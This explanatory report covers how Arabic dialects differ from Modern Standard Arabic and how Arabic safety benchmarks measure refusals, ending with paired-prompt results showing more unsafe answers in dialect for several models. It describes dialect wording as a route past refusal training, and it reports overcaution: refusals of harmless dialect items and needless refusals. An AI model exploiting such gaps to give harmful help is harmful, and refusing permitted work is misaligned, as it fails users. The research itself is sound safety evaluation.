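# Arabic Dialects and Modern Standard Arabic in Language Model Safety

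## How do the spoken Arabics differ from Modern Standard Arabic?

Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal language of newspapers, schoolbooks and laws, is much the same from Morocco to Oman, but none of the more than 400 million native speakers of Arabic grew up speaking it. At home, and now also in texts and online posts, they use regional dialects, which differ from MSA and from one another in vocabulary, grammar and sound. Language models receive requests in all of these varieties, but developers have mostly used examples in English and MSA to train them to decline harmful requests, and most Arabic safety tests also use MSA. Researchers have therefore begun to check whether a model that behaves well in MSA behaves equally well in the dialects.

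### A formal variety and an everyday one

Arabic speakers use MSA for news bulletins, official documents, textbooks and sermons, and dialect for conversation, songs, soap operas, text messages and most social media. Linguists call this division diglossia, a term the American linguist Charles Ferguson made standard in 1959. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026) points out that Arab pupils use both in mathematics, reading it in MSA and hearing the teacher explain it in dialect.

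Children learn the dialect from their parents and MSA at school, as a second language. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of how language models handle dialect, stresses that people with little schooling may never master MSA. A chatbot that was safe only in MSA would therefore be safer for well-educated users than for those with little schooling.

Most of the research deals with four groups of dialects. Egyptian is the most widely understood, thanks to decades of film and television from Cairo. Levantine includes Syrian, Lebanese, Palestinian and Jordanian. "Gulf" is a loose label for the dialects of the Arabian Peninsula. It covers Kuwaiti and Emirati, and researchers often include Saudi, although Riyadh and Jeddah have different dialects. Maghrebi is the Arabic of North Africa west of Egypt, including Moroccan, Algerian and Tunisian. Iraqi Arabic is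 outside these four groups.

Arabic dialects change gradually from one area to the next, and speakers of distant dialects can struggle to understand each other. Robinson and colleagues cite an estimate that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian.

How far a dialect is from MSA depends on the topic. *DIALECTALARABICMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) compares the vocabulary of some 3,000 exam questions translated into MSA and five dialects. For each pair of versions, it divides the number of distinct words they share by the total number of distinct words across both. Saudi shared most with MSA, at 0.70, followed by Emirati at 0.61, Egyptian at 0.59, Syrian at 0.51 and Moroccan at 0.41. An earlier study of travel phrases had placed Saudi much farther from MSA and Moroccan relatively closer. Exam questions are full of technical terms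 that every variety takes from MSA, but everyday sentences are not. Robinson and colleagues print two everyday sentences ("I want to tell you something very good" and "I didn't see that glass of water") whose MSA, Egyptian and Jordanian versions have no written word in common.

### One sentence in five varieties

Even "How are you?" changes. Said to a man, it is *kayfa haluka* in MSA, *kifak* in Levantine and *izzayak* in Egyptian, in the renderings given in *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models. A longer sentence shows more of the machinery. "I found only this old book" comes out in Arabic as "I did not find except this old book":

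- MSA: *lam ajid siwa hadha l-kitab al-qadim*
- Egyptian (Cairo): *ma-l'et-sh illa l-ketab el-'adim da*
- Levantine (Damascus): *ma la'et illa ha-l-ktab l-'dim*
- Gulf (Kuwait): *ma liget illa ha-l-kitab il-qadim*
- Maghrebi (Casablanca): *ma-lqit ghir had le-ktab le-qdim*

Word by word, with an apostrophe for the catch in the throat in the middle of "uh-oh":

| Meaning | MSA | Egyptian | Levantine | Gulf | Moroccan |
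|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | *lam* | *ma- … -sh* | *ma* | *ma* | *ma-* |
| I find / I found | *ajid* | *l'et* | *la'et* | *liget* | *lqit* |
| except | *siwa* | *illa* | *illa* | *illa* | *ghir* |
| this | *hadha* | *da* (last word) | *ha-* | *ha-* | *had* |
| the book | *l-kitab* | *l-ketab* | *l-ktab* | *l-kitab* | *le-ktab* |
| the old | *al-qadim* | *el-'adim* | *l-'dim* | *il-qadim* | *le-qdim* |

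All four dialects keep the noun and the adjective, but the vowels change, and Cairo and Damascus drop the *q*. Almost everything else differs. MSA uses a different verb for "find" and forms the negative past by putting *lam* before a present-tense form (*ajid*, where *a-* means "I"). The dialects put *ma* before a past-tense form, where the final *-t* means "I". Egyptians also end the negative with *-sh* and put "this" after the noun.

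Present-tense verbs also differ. Egyptians add the prefix *b-* for habitual or ongoing actions. *Automatic Arabic Dialect Identification Systems for Written Texts* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that "I write" begins with *a-* in most dialects of the Peninsula but with *n-* in Moroccan. In MSA, *n-* means "we". Tunisian uses the same prefix as Moroccan, along with a two-part *ma … sh* negative like the Egyptian one, according to *TArC* (2020), a project that collected Tunisian messages.

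Some familiar-looking words are easy to misread because their meaning changes between dialects. One example from the survey is *mashi*, which means "OK" in Egyptian and Levantine but "not" in Moroccan. A person or model that assumes the wrong dialect can mistake a refusal for consent. Moroccan also uses European loanwords for everyday things. In Abo Mokh and colleagues' arithmetic problem about an egg seller, the Moroccan version has *firma* for "farm" and *simana* for "week", where the MSA version has Arabic words.

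### Spelling, mixing and Arabizi

No authority sets the spelling of dialects. People write what they hear, borrow the spelling of the related MSA word, or combine the two. The guidelines that Abo Mokh and colleagues gave their translators include an example from earlier research, in which a single Egyptian word, *mabi'ulhash* ("he does not say it"), had more than 20 spellings. A Google search in 2017 returned about 26,000 hits for the most common spelling, about 13,000 for the next, and ten or fewer for each of the rarest.

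Individual writers also spell inconsistently. *Curras + Baladi* (2022), a collection of Palestinian and Lebanese text, notes that one person may spell a word two ways in the same sentence, and *A Large Scale Corpus of Gulf Arabic* (2016) describes the same inconsistency among Gulf writers. Linguists have devised a common spelling for research, but ordinary users do not follow it. A language model can split each variant into different fragments of text, some of them rare in its training data.

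Writers also switch between dialect and MSA, often within a sentence. A colloquial message may include a prayer or an official phrase in MSA. Researchers therefore score "dialectness" on a scale from 0 (pure MSA) to 1 (fully dialectal), and identify the specific dialect separately. Often more than one dialect is correct, since a short sentence may be equally good Syrian, Jordanian and Palestinian. Robinson and colleagues cite a finding that 66% of one dialect classifier's apparent errors were not errors. A "Jordanian" label in a dataset may reflect where the sentence came from more than its wording.

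Arabizi is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. It arose when phones handled Arabic script badly, and people kept using it after phones improved. Digits stand for sounds that English and French lack, such as 7 for a breathy *h* (as in *7abibi*, "my love") and 3 for a consonant made deep in the throat. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 189 Arabic speakers about Arabizi. More respondents said their use had fallen since they began texting than said it had risen, and ten Egyptians had stopped using it. Others, particularly in Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia, preferred it to Arabic script. The sample leans towards researchers and students in their twenties to forties, so it cannot show how common Arabizi is among other groups, such as teenagers.

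It does show how people spell. Lebanese participants wrote the adjective from the sentence above, *qadim* ("old"), as *adim*, *2adim* and *kadeem*, while Tunisians wrote it as *9dim*, *gdim*, *kdim*, *9adim* and *gdime*. Spelling within a country is partly consistent, since 18 of the 29 Tunisian answers were *9dim*. But conventions differ between countries. An 8 represents *gh* in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia, and *h* in Algeria and Morocco. Because many writers drop or merge vowels, *matar* can mean either "rain" or "airport".

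### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model starts out as a network trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This training teaches it a good deal of language but gives it no policy about what to decline, so developers add one afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model on example prompts paired with the answers they want, such as polite refusals for harmful prompts and helpful replies for harmless ones. Preference training usually follows. One common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjusts the model to make the better answer more likely. Fanar, an Arabic-centred model, went through several rounds of SFT and then DPO, according to *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026).

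The harmless training examples matter as much as the harmful ones. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models on refusals alone as a diagnostic. Within 30 training steps, all five were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts.

Developers can add a guard model, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It can check the user's request before the chat model answers, and it can check the answer, either whole or piece by piece as it appears. Researchers also use guard models as judges in evaluations with thousands of answers, too many for people to read. Because a guard model has its own training data, it may have its own weaknesses in dialect.

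There is a decent argument that a refusal learned from formal wording should extend to colloquial wording. The text from which models first learn language probably includes many dialects, so a model may well treat *lam ajid* and *ma-lqit* as near-equivalents. If refusal depends on what a request means, the wording should matter little. Zbib and colleagues found some support for this. In each of their five models, a single direction in the internal activity separated harmful cases from harmless ones quite well (scores of 0.91 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, their prompts were mostly in MSA, so the result does not establish that dialect triggers the same signal.

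The contrary argument starts from the training data. Robinson and colleagues observe that the human-labelled examples for the later stages of training are typically in MSA, and that newly collected ones tend to be formal in tone. A model could therefore learn to associate refusal partly with formal vocabulary. An unfamiliar verb, a phonetic spelling or a string of digits might then make refusal less likely, even when the model understands enough of the request to answer it. (How well models understand dialect, and how readily they write it, is a separate but related question.) A model can also wrongly refuse a harmless request if a colloquial word in it resembles something dangerous. Because neither argument settles the matter, researchers use paired prompts, which put the same request in several varieties so that only the wording differs.

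### What the studies measure

Three outcomes need separate names. A model may refuse a harmful request, which is what developers want. It may give a harmful answer to a harmful request. Or it may refuse a harmless request, which fails the user.

The harmful-prompt refusal rate, H, is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses. The benign refusal rate, B, is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. A good model has a high H and a low B. Neither rate is enough alone, since a model can get a perfect H by refusing every prompt or a perfect B by refusing none. Before any extra training by Zbib and colleagues, the Arabic-centred model ALLaM had an H of 86% and a B of 19%, while the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a multilingual model, had an H of 70% and a B of 8%. ALLaM refused more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones, so which model is preferable depends on the use.

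Dialect alone can affect whether a system refuses a harmless request. *Mizan* (2026), a test of models on Iraqi Arabic, reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, refused 6 of 50 harmless comprehension items in Iraqi dialect and none in MSA. No other system in the test refused any. The only output was a notice about restricted cyber content, so the block may have come from a separate safety filter rather than the model's own refusal training. Six refusals are few, but they recurred in repeated runs.

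The unsafe-response rate, which papers usually call attack success rate (ASR), is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge labels unsafe. The rate depends heavily on how borderline answers are counted. Some guards label an answer "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on context, and Abdelnasser and colleagues report the rate with and without counting these answers as unsafe. For the second version of Fanar, the two rates are 9.2% and 4.2% across MSA and five dialects together.

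The unsafe-response rate can be lower than 100% minus H, because some answers that fail to refuse a harmful prompt effectively are not themselves harmful. Zbib and colleagues had people examine 44 such failures and found that 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some of the requested content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user toward something safe. So if H drops by ten points in Moroccan Arabic, for example, the rate of harmful answers may have risen by much less, particularly if the model misunderstood the question.

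Macro-F1 measures how well a classifier, such as a detector of offensive posts, performs. For each class, precision is the share of posts placed in that class that belong there, and recall is the share of posts belonging there that the classifier found. Macro-F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), then averages the results across classes with equal weight. Abuse is usually rare, so equal weighting prevents a detector from scoring well by ignoring it. If 90 posts in 100 are clean, a detector that calls everything clean is right 90% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.47.

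Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree after allowing for chance. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Zbib and colleagues' two annotators agreed on whether an answer was a refusal 89% of the time. They would have agreed about half the time by guessing, so kappa is 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

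## Which Arabic do safety tests use?

Arabic safety tests mostly use MSA. The best-known ones are either in MSA or mix varieties without reliable labels, so none of them can show whether dialect changes how a model behaves. To show that, a test would need harmful requests in at least two varieties, a reliable label on each, and matching content across varieties. The content has to match because if a test's Moroccan prompts were mainly about drugs and its MSA prompts mainly about insults, a model might refuse them at different rates even if dialect had no effect. Abdelnasser and colleagues built SalamahBench, a set of paired prompts in MSA and five dialects, because they found no earlier Arabic test that met all three conditions.

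### Tests in MSA

*AraTrust* (Alghamdi, Masoud and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 522 multiple-choice questions on truthfulness, ethics, privacy, illegal activities, mental and physical health, unfairness and offensive language. People wrote all of them, but *AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025) notes that many come from college exams or are adapted from older tests and web pages. GPT-4 did best in the original evaluation, while the open models AceGPT 7B and Jais 13B struggled to reach 60%. The larger Jais 2 model has since scored 90%.

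AraTrust uses multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't test whether a model declines harmful requests. A model that picks the lawful answer may still help a user break the law.

*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) looked at free-form answers. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. ASAS, the Arabic Safety Index, contains 801 human-written red-team prompts in MSA, each with an ideal answer, also in MSA. A quarter of the prompts concern Islam and Arab culture, and the rest cover more familiar risks, such as violence, sexual content, weapons and self-harm.

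Trained annotators rated the answers of seven models on a four-point scale from safe to extremely unsafe. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave safe answers to 68% of the prompts, ALLaM to 58% and OpenAI's GPT-4o to 54%. Annotators rated 62% of GPT-4o's unsafe answers extremely unsafe. Across models, weapons and controlled substances were among the weakest categories, and violence and hate was the strongest.

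These figures come from attacks on 2025 models. The red-teamers tried to get the most harmful answer they could and kept the most effective prompt in each scenario. GPT-4o's score therefore does not mean that it gave harmful answers to nearly half of ordinary users' harmful requests.

Abed and colleagues also looked for needless caution and found no clear safety reason for 18.5% of Fanar's refusals, compared with 6.5% of Claude's. Their use of human raters is a strength, especially since GPT-4o did poorly when they tried it as the judge. But they tested only MSA and left dialects to future work.

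### Questions about Egypt are not questions in Egyptian

Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted a Chinese test in *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*. The team, based mainly at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, had a Chinese speaker translate the questions into English and an Arabic speaker translate the English into Arabic. They then replaced Chinese names, places, companies and events with Arab ones. For example, a question about whether a teammate called Wang Cong is an idiot became one about Omar, and the technology company Tencent became Almarai, a Saudi dairy company. This produced 2,726 questions.

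They added 3,073 more questions on sensitive Arab topics, including politics, human rights and disputed history. They started with 1,024 direct questions and rewrote each one twice, once to disguise the risk and once to make the question harmless while keeping the sensitive words. The translated questions come in the same three types, so about a third of the full set of 5,799 is harmless.

It is less clear which variety of Arabic the dataset uses. Ashraf and colleagues write that they considered the dialects and cultures of 22 countries, and *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI, repeats the point about dialects. *Jais 2* credits the regional questions to 22 native speakers, which would suggest a range of dialects. However, Ashraf and colleagues mention only one native speaker as the drafter, so 22 may be the number of countries,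 mistakenly given as the number of speakers. They also write that their dataset may not fully capture dialect variation.

Their printed examples are in MSA, including one about corruption in Lebanon and another about attitudes to the law in Upper Egypt. Mubarak and colleagues class the whole dataset as MSA. Abdelnasser and colleagues, who reused its harmful questions, describe some as aimed at Egyptian contexts but found no record of which variety each question is in. The dataset can therefore test how a model handles Egyptian or Lebanese topics, but it cannot isolate the effect of dialect wording.

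RTP-LX, a toxicity test in 28 languages, comes closer to everyday speech. Abdelnasser and colleagues report that its Arabic part has 1,050 prompts and that the translators were speakers of Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi Arabic. A thousand of the prompts come from an English collection of web text, and the test's makers wrote the other 50 by hand. The dialect label is missing for 1,000 of the 1,050 prompts. Most prompts are sentence fragments, full of coarse language, for a model to continue, so they test whether it produces toxic text more than whether it refuses a harmful request.

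Other multilingual tests have Arabic parts that began as machine translations from English. One of these, X-Safety, has 2,800 Arabic prompts, all in MSA and corrected by professional translators. Machine translation can make a test easier by accident. The model used to translate another set, PGPrompts, refused some of the source prompts, so the Arabic version has less harmful content than the original.

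### Does AraSafe have dialect labels?

AraSafe is the most natural of these tests, and its dialect content has caused the most confusion. Mubarak and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), which also develops Fanar, recruited 110 people through companies in Egypt and Syria. They asked the participants to chat with Arabic models in MSA, in their own dialect and, where appropriate, in English. The participants wrote more than 120,000 prompts in three months. Some were meant to test the models on harmful topics, and others were everyday requests about subjects such as sport, religion or grammar.

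Two experts labelled a random sample of 12,141 prompts as safe or as one of eight kinds of harm. They agreed on whether a prompt was harmful 97% of the time. The published counts add up to 1,258 harmful prompts, but later researchers, using slightly different totals, report 1,254.

On dialect, the later papers conflict. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, whose own dataset has country labels from native speakers, list AraSafe as having automatic regional labels. Abdelnasser and colleagues list it as having no variety labels at all. Each description is partly right. Mubarak and colleagues ran a dialect-identification program over the prompts to estimate the make-up of the collection, but they report only the totals:

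| Variety | Share | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | 84% | 10,214 |
| Gulf | 5% | 582 |
| Levantine | 5% | 549 |
| North African | 4% | 454 |
| Nile Valley | 3% | 305 |

Regional figures do exist, and Zaghouani and colleagues describe them as automatic. But they are estimates for the whole set, and the two experts labelled harm, not dialect. Abdelnasser and colleagues' description is the safer guide for comparing refusals across dialects.

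The estimates look unreliable. When Mubarak and colleagues checked 500 prompts by hand, they classed about 90% as MSA, so the program may have overcounted dialect. It also assigned nearly twice as many prompts to the Gulf as to the Nile Valley, although 74 of the 110 participants were Egyptian and 8 Sudanese, and only one came from Saudi Arabia and one from Yemen. Misclassification seems the most likely explanation, though some participants may have written far more than others or used more dialect.

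Even perfect labels would not help much. If harmful prompts are in dialect as often as the other prompts, about 200 of them are in dialect, or about 50 for each of the four regions. If a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts, its refusal rate measured on 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The prompts' topics also differ by region. Zbib and colleagues sensibly treated their main AraSafe results as measurements of MSA.

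They also used the prompts differently from Mubarak and colleagues, who had asked models to label each prompt as safe or harmful without answering it. On that task, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 89.0% and Fanar 78.9%. ALLaM had 47.1%, slightly worse than if it had labeled every prompt safe. Yet, as noted earlier, ALLaM refused 86% of the harmful prompts when it received them as ordinary requests. A model can therefore be bad at labeling harmful prompts and still be fairly good at refusing them, so an AraSafe classification score is a poor substitute for a refusal rate.

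The five main tests compare as follows.

| Test | Size | Variety | What the model does | Dialect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraTrust | 522 | MSA | Picks an answer | None |
| Ashraf and colleagues | 5,799 | Apparently MSA | Answers freely | None |
| AraSafe | 12,141 | 84–90% MSA, the rest dialect | Labels the prompt | Automatic totals only |
| RTP-LX, Arabic part | 1,050 | Egyptian, Levantine, Saudi | Continues a text | Missing for 1,000 prompts |
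| ASAS | 801 | MSA | Answers freely, under attack | None |

### The dispute over political questions

Another problem is that the results from Ashraf and colleagues' dataset depend heavily on what the judge counts as unsafe.

Ashraf and colleagues tested five models and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. On contested topics, it judged each answer twice, from a government's point of view and from an opposition's. An answer that denied corruption could be rated safe from the government's side and unsafe from the opposition's. On the general questions, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 14.5% for GPT-4o to 35.3% for AceGPT. On the regional questions it was much higher, at 55% to 78% from the government's side and 34% to 53% from the opposition's. Ashraf and colleagues contrast their overall rates with figures below 4% in English and Chinese, but those tests used different questions, so the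 gap can't be attributed to language alone.

Ashraf and colleagues knew that their judge, GPT-4o, was too strict. One annotator checked a sample of 300 Arabic answers, and the published percentages imply that GPT-4o flagged 42 of them as unsafe. The annotator agreed about 23 of those and found 8 that GPT-4o had missed, for a total of 31. The researchers defend this strictness by arguing that missing a harmful answer is worse than raising a false alarm. However, the sample covered only five of the six risk areas, apparently leaving out the regional questions, where the rates were highest.

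The *Jais 2* team, some of them at the same university, objected to that part. They repeated the evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge, read a random sample of the answers, and found that many of those marked unsafe were harmless. They traced the problem to the first question in the regional scoring guide, which was whether the model refused to answer, so a model could lose marks for a calm and balanced reply. The team changed the question so that a model could pass either by refusing or by giving an unbiased answer that attacked nobody, and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge.

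Scores rose sharply. The two teams tested different releases of the same model families, so the comparison is rough. Each cell gives the share of answers judged safe, first by Ashraf and colleagues and then by the *Jais 2* team:

| Model family | General questions | Regional, government view | Regional, opposition view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 30B | 82% → 80% | 42% → 87% | 60% → 96% |
| AceGPT 7B / 8B | 65% → 67% | 37% → 66% | 60% → 80% |
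| Qwen 7B | 77% → 71% | 44% → 70% | 63% → 90% |
| Llama 8B | 68% → 84% | 22% → 92% | 47% → 96% |

The new wording applied only to the regional questions, and those scores changed most. On the general questions, scores for three of the four families changed by six points or less. This pattern fits the diagnosis in *Jais 2*, although the new judge and the newer models must account for some of the rise.

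The *Jais 2* team have the better case on the wording. An even-handed answer about a border dispute is not harmful, and a test that rewards only refusal will favour models that are useless on politics. But *Jais 2* doesn't report how many false positives the team found or how often GPT-5 agrees with people. The revised guide also still has a political slant. For regional disputes, one criterion is whether the answer confirms the country's narrative and historical claims, so the guide counts loyalty to a government's position as part of safety.

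The *Jais 2* team's own models did not score highest on the revised test, even though the team had trained them on 116,000 generated questions and answers, using risk categories adapted from the same test. The 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 gave safe answers to 83% of general questions, and to 89% and 93% of regional questions from the government and opposition views, respectively. The much smaller Fanar scored 88%, 97% and 99%.

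Adding a safety prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question, raised the large model's scores to 88%, 99% and nearly 100%. The Arabic version of the prompt instructs the model to keep political and cultural answers short and general, and to avoid details and the views of any party. Such answers are unlikely to offend anyone, but they may not be very useful. The reported scores do not include a benign refusal rate, which might show any loss of usefulness.

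### What Arabic developers report

*Jais 2* does not split any of these safety scores by variety, even though the models' training data includes 17 dialects and Arabizi, and the same report tests how well they identify and translate dialects. The safety test is mostly in MSA, so the results don't show how safe the models are in dialect.

They also report that the large model labelled 88% of prompts correctly on AraSafe, which they describe as about 24,000 prompts in MSA and the major dialects, 45% of them safe. Those numbers fit the 12,141 human-written prompts plus 12,264 harmful ones that Mubarak and colleagues generated with GPT-4o to train classifiers. If they used that mixture, GPT-4o wrote about nine in ten of the harmful prompts, and the score would be weak evidence of how well the model labels harmful requests from real users in any variety of Arabic.

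QCRI, which develops Fanar, has concentrated on culture. Its researchers Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2026) trained FanarGuard, a guard model for Arabic and English, on more than 468,000 pairs of prompts and answers that a panel of language models had scored for harmlessness and cultural awareness. They also wrote a test of over 1,000 prompts that touch on Arab social norms. In its notes on the released data, QCRI cautions that norms vary between countries and communities and that the dataset does not represent all Arabic speakers.

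## Does the same request draw more harmful answers in dialect?

Some models give more harmful answers in dialect. Abdelnasser and colleagues put 8,270 harmful requests to four language models in MSA and again in Egyptian, Lebanese, Syrian, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. Karnak, an Arabic-English model from the Applied Innovation Center, gave unsafe answers more often in every dialect than in MSA. Qwen 3.8, a multilingual model, and Fanar did too, though Fanar's increases were small. ALLaM was slightly safer in dialect on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

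These results come from the September 2026 version of SalamahBench. The March version had no matching dialect prompts, so it could not isolate the effect of dialect.

### Building the paired prompts

Abdelnasser and colleagues started with nine collections of prompts. Five already had Arabic text: AraSafe, RTP-LX, X-Safety, the dataset by Ashraf and colleagues, and LinguaSafe, a test in 12 languages. The other four were in English, and the team translated them with Google Translate, which does not filter out harmful text. A native speaker familiar with AI safety then corrected the translations. PGPrompts came from one of these English collections, and by translating that collection directly, the team avoided the gaps that refusals had left in the Arabic version of PGPrompts.

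The team removed prompts that the original collections marked as harmless, corrected spelling mistakes in AraSafe, and sorted the remaining prompts by type of harm, using the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They left out one of the 12 categories, unqualified professional advice, because a disclaimer can make such an answer acceptable and guard models do not assess disclaimers reliably. That left 11 categories and a mixed group called "Others". The team classed Ashraf and colleagues' political and regional questions as not harmful in themselves, so the dispute over how to score those questions should have little effect on the results.

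Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, screened the prompts, and two native speakers then reviewed 10,754 of them and kept 8,270. To check their consistency, both speakers independently labelled the same random sample of 500. They agreed on whether a prompt was harmful 94% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.82). They agreed about as often on the type of harm, but that was easier because they only had to accept or reject a proposed category. Each of the remaining 10,254 prompts was reviewed by only one of them.

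The Others category contains the rejected categories, along with misinformation, manipulative role-play and other material that fit no named category. It has 3,503 prompts, or 42% of the test.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, then translated each MSA prompt into five dialects. In a second pass, it compared each translation with the MSA original and revised it for naturalness, grammar, completeness and tone. So far, a native speaker has audited only a sample of the Egyptian versions.

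Because the prompts are harmful, the translator sometimes refused to translate them. If a refusal went undetected, the models would receive an apology in Moroccan Arabic instead of a harmful prompt. Every model would respond harmlessly, and Moroccan would look safer than it is. The team therefore had another Google model, Gemma 4, check each translation for refusals. In a trial on 5,580 items, about half of them deliberately replaced with refusals, Gemma classified 99.9% correctly.

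Gemma found 157 refusals among Gemini's first translations. Gemini retried each of these up to two times, and Gemma translated any prompt that Gemini still refused. Only two detected refusals remained. The six versions, including the MSA originals, total 49,620 prompts.

AraSafe and RTP-LX contain some dialect, and any that remained in the MSA set would make the measured gap between MSA and dialect smaller than the true one.

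The models answered with their randomness setting at zero, so that differences between answers would mostly reflect the prompts. Qwen3Guard, the guard model that agreed best with human labels, judged the answers, and the main figures count those it labelled "controversial" as unsafe. Almost all the answers that people checked were in MSA, whichever variety of Arabic the question used. The scores are for models alone rather than complete products, which can include other safeguards. For example, *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on the 27-billion-parameter version of Fanar, lists FanarGuard as a separate safety filter.

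### Measuring the change

Abdelnasser and colleagues calculate the unsafe-response rate separately for each of the 11 named harm categories, then average the 11 rates with equal weight (macro-averaging). The average excludes the "Others" category.

Dialect Shift is the difference between a model's average in a dialect and its average in MSA. If R(c, d) is the unsafe-response rate for harm category c in variety d, then

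Dialect Shift(d) = average over the 11 categories of [R(c, d) − R(c, MSA)]

Karnak's rate of unsafe answers averages 21.5% in MSA and 26.6% in Lebanese, so its Dialect Shift in Lebanese is 26.6 − 21.5 = +5.1 percentage points. A positive shift means more unsafe answers in dialect.

A model can become less safe on one subject and safer on another, and the two changes can cancel out. The team therefore also calculates a Category-Specific Dialect Deviation (CSDD), which is the change in one category minus the model's average change:

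CSDD(c, d) = [R(c, d) − R(c, MSA)] − Dialect Shift(d)

On intellectual property, which includes requests for the full text of copyrighted books, ALLaM's unsafe-response rate rises 17.5 points, from 22.9% in MSA to 40.4% in Moroccan. ALLaM's Dialect Shift in Moroccan is +0.9 points, which leaves a deviation of +16.6 points, so nearly all of the increase is specific to this category.

The deviation is easy to misread because it compares the change in one category with the same model's changes in other categories. Karnak's hate-speech rate rises from 7.2% to 7.8% in Lebanese, but its deviation is −4.4 because other categories rose much more. In Egyptian, Karnak's privacy rate rises by more than half, from 7.7% to 12.1%, yet its deviation is only +1.2. Someone worried about leaked personal information would care about the increase rather than the deviation.

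Equal weighting also gives small categories a lot of influence. There are 106 prompts on child sexual exploitation and 1,046 on hate, so one changed answer in the smaller category moves the average about ten times as far. For Karnak in Egyptian, a net increase of 15 unsafe answers on defamation adds 1.2 points to the Dialect Shift, while a net increase of 33 on nonviolent crime adds less than 0.4.

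Weighting each category equally keeps the larger ones from outweighing weapons and self-harm in the overall result. The size of each category reflects what earlier researchers happened to collect, not how often people ask for such things. But equal weights also make copyright infringement count as much as weapons of mass destruction, and few people would rank those harms equally.

### How far the rates moved

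The table gives each model's average unsafe-response rate in MSA and its Dialect Shift in percentage points. Brackets show approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published counts of answers that changed.

| Model | MSA rate | Egyptian | Lebanese | Syrian | Saudi | Moroccan | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnak | 21.5% | +3.3 (1.8 to 4.7) | +5.1 (3.5 to 6.7) | +4.2 (2.6 to 5.8) | +2.6 (1.1 to 4.1) | +4.4 (2.8 to 6.1) | +3.9 |
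| Fanar | 11.4% | +1.5 (0.1 to 2.8) | +2.2 (0.8 to 3.5) | +1.3 (−0.1 to 2.6) | +1.5 (0.2 to 2.9) | +1.1 (−0.3 to 2.6) | +1.5 |
| ALLaM | 7.4% | −1.6 (−2.7 to −0.5) | −1.0 (−2.1 to 0.1) | −0.8 (−2.0 to 0.3) | −1.3 (−2.3 to −0.2) | +0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1) | −0.8 |

Karnak's result is clear, since all five intervals are well above zero. Fanar's is weaker, since its intervals for Syrian and Moroccan include zero and those for Egyptian and Saudi only just exclude it. Still, all five of Fanar's estimates are positive, and Abdelnasser and colleagues find the mean shift statistically significant for both models.

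They tested Qwen 3.8 separately to see whether the problem was confined to models built mainly for Arabic, and found that Qwen has it too. Its average rate is 1.3% in MSA and between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. Its Dialect Shift ranges from +2.0 to +4.6, and each of the five increases is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test prompts.

ALLaM is the exception, with a lower rate of harmful answers in four of the five dialects than in MSA. For Egyptian and Saudi, the interval excludes zero. The mean shift of −0.8 is still indistinguishable from zero because all five comparisons use the same MSA answers. If ALLaM happened to do badly on these prompts in MSA, all five dialects would look better by comparison, so the similar results are much weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

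*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of changes in model behaviour, uses several paraphrases of each question, which are not independent of one another. To estimate uncertainty, it repeatedly resamples its data, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. The same reasoning applies to five translations of one prompt.

The intervals in the table reflect only the random variation from sampling prompts. Mistranslated prompts and judging mistakes can introduce errors that more prompts would not average out.

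### Telling a shift from chance

Because the prompts are paired, researchers can compare the dialect and Modern Standard Arabic answers to each request. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, recommends this kind of question-level comparison when two models are tested on the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to two varieties of Arabic. Some requests are much more likely than others to get an unsafe answer, and pairing removes much of that variation by comparing each request only with its own counterpart.

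Karnak's answers on weapons show how the significance test works. For 153 of the category's 231 prompts, the Lebanese and MSA answers were either both labeled safe or both labeled unsafe, so these prompts give no evidence about which variety is worse. For the other 78, the answer was unsafe only in Lebanese in 58 cases and unsafe only in MSA in 20. The difference, 38 out of 231, is the 16.5-point increase in Karnak's unsafe-response rate on weapons from MSA to Lebanese.

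If dialect made no difference, each of the 78 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 58 to 20 would then occur less than once in 10,000 times (exact McNemar test).

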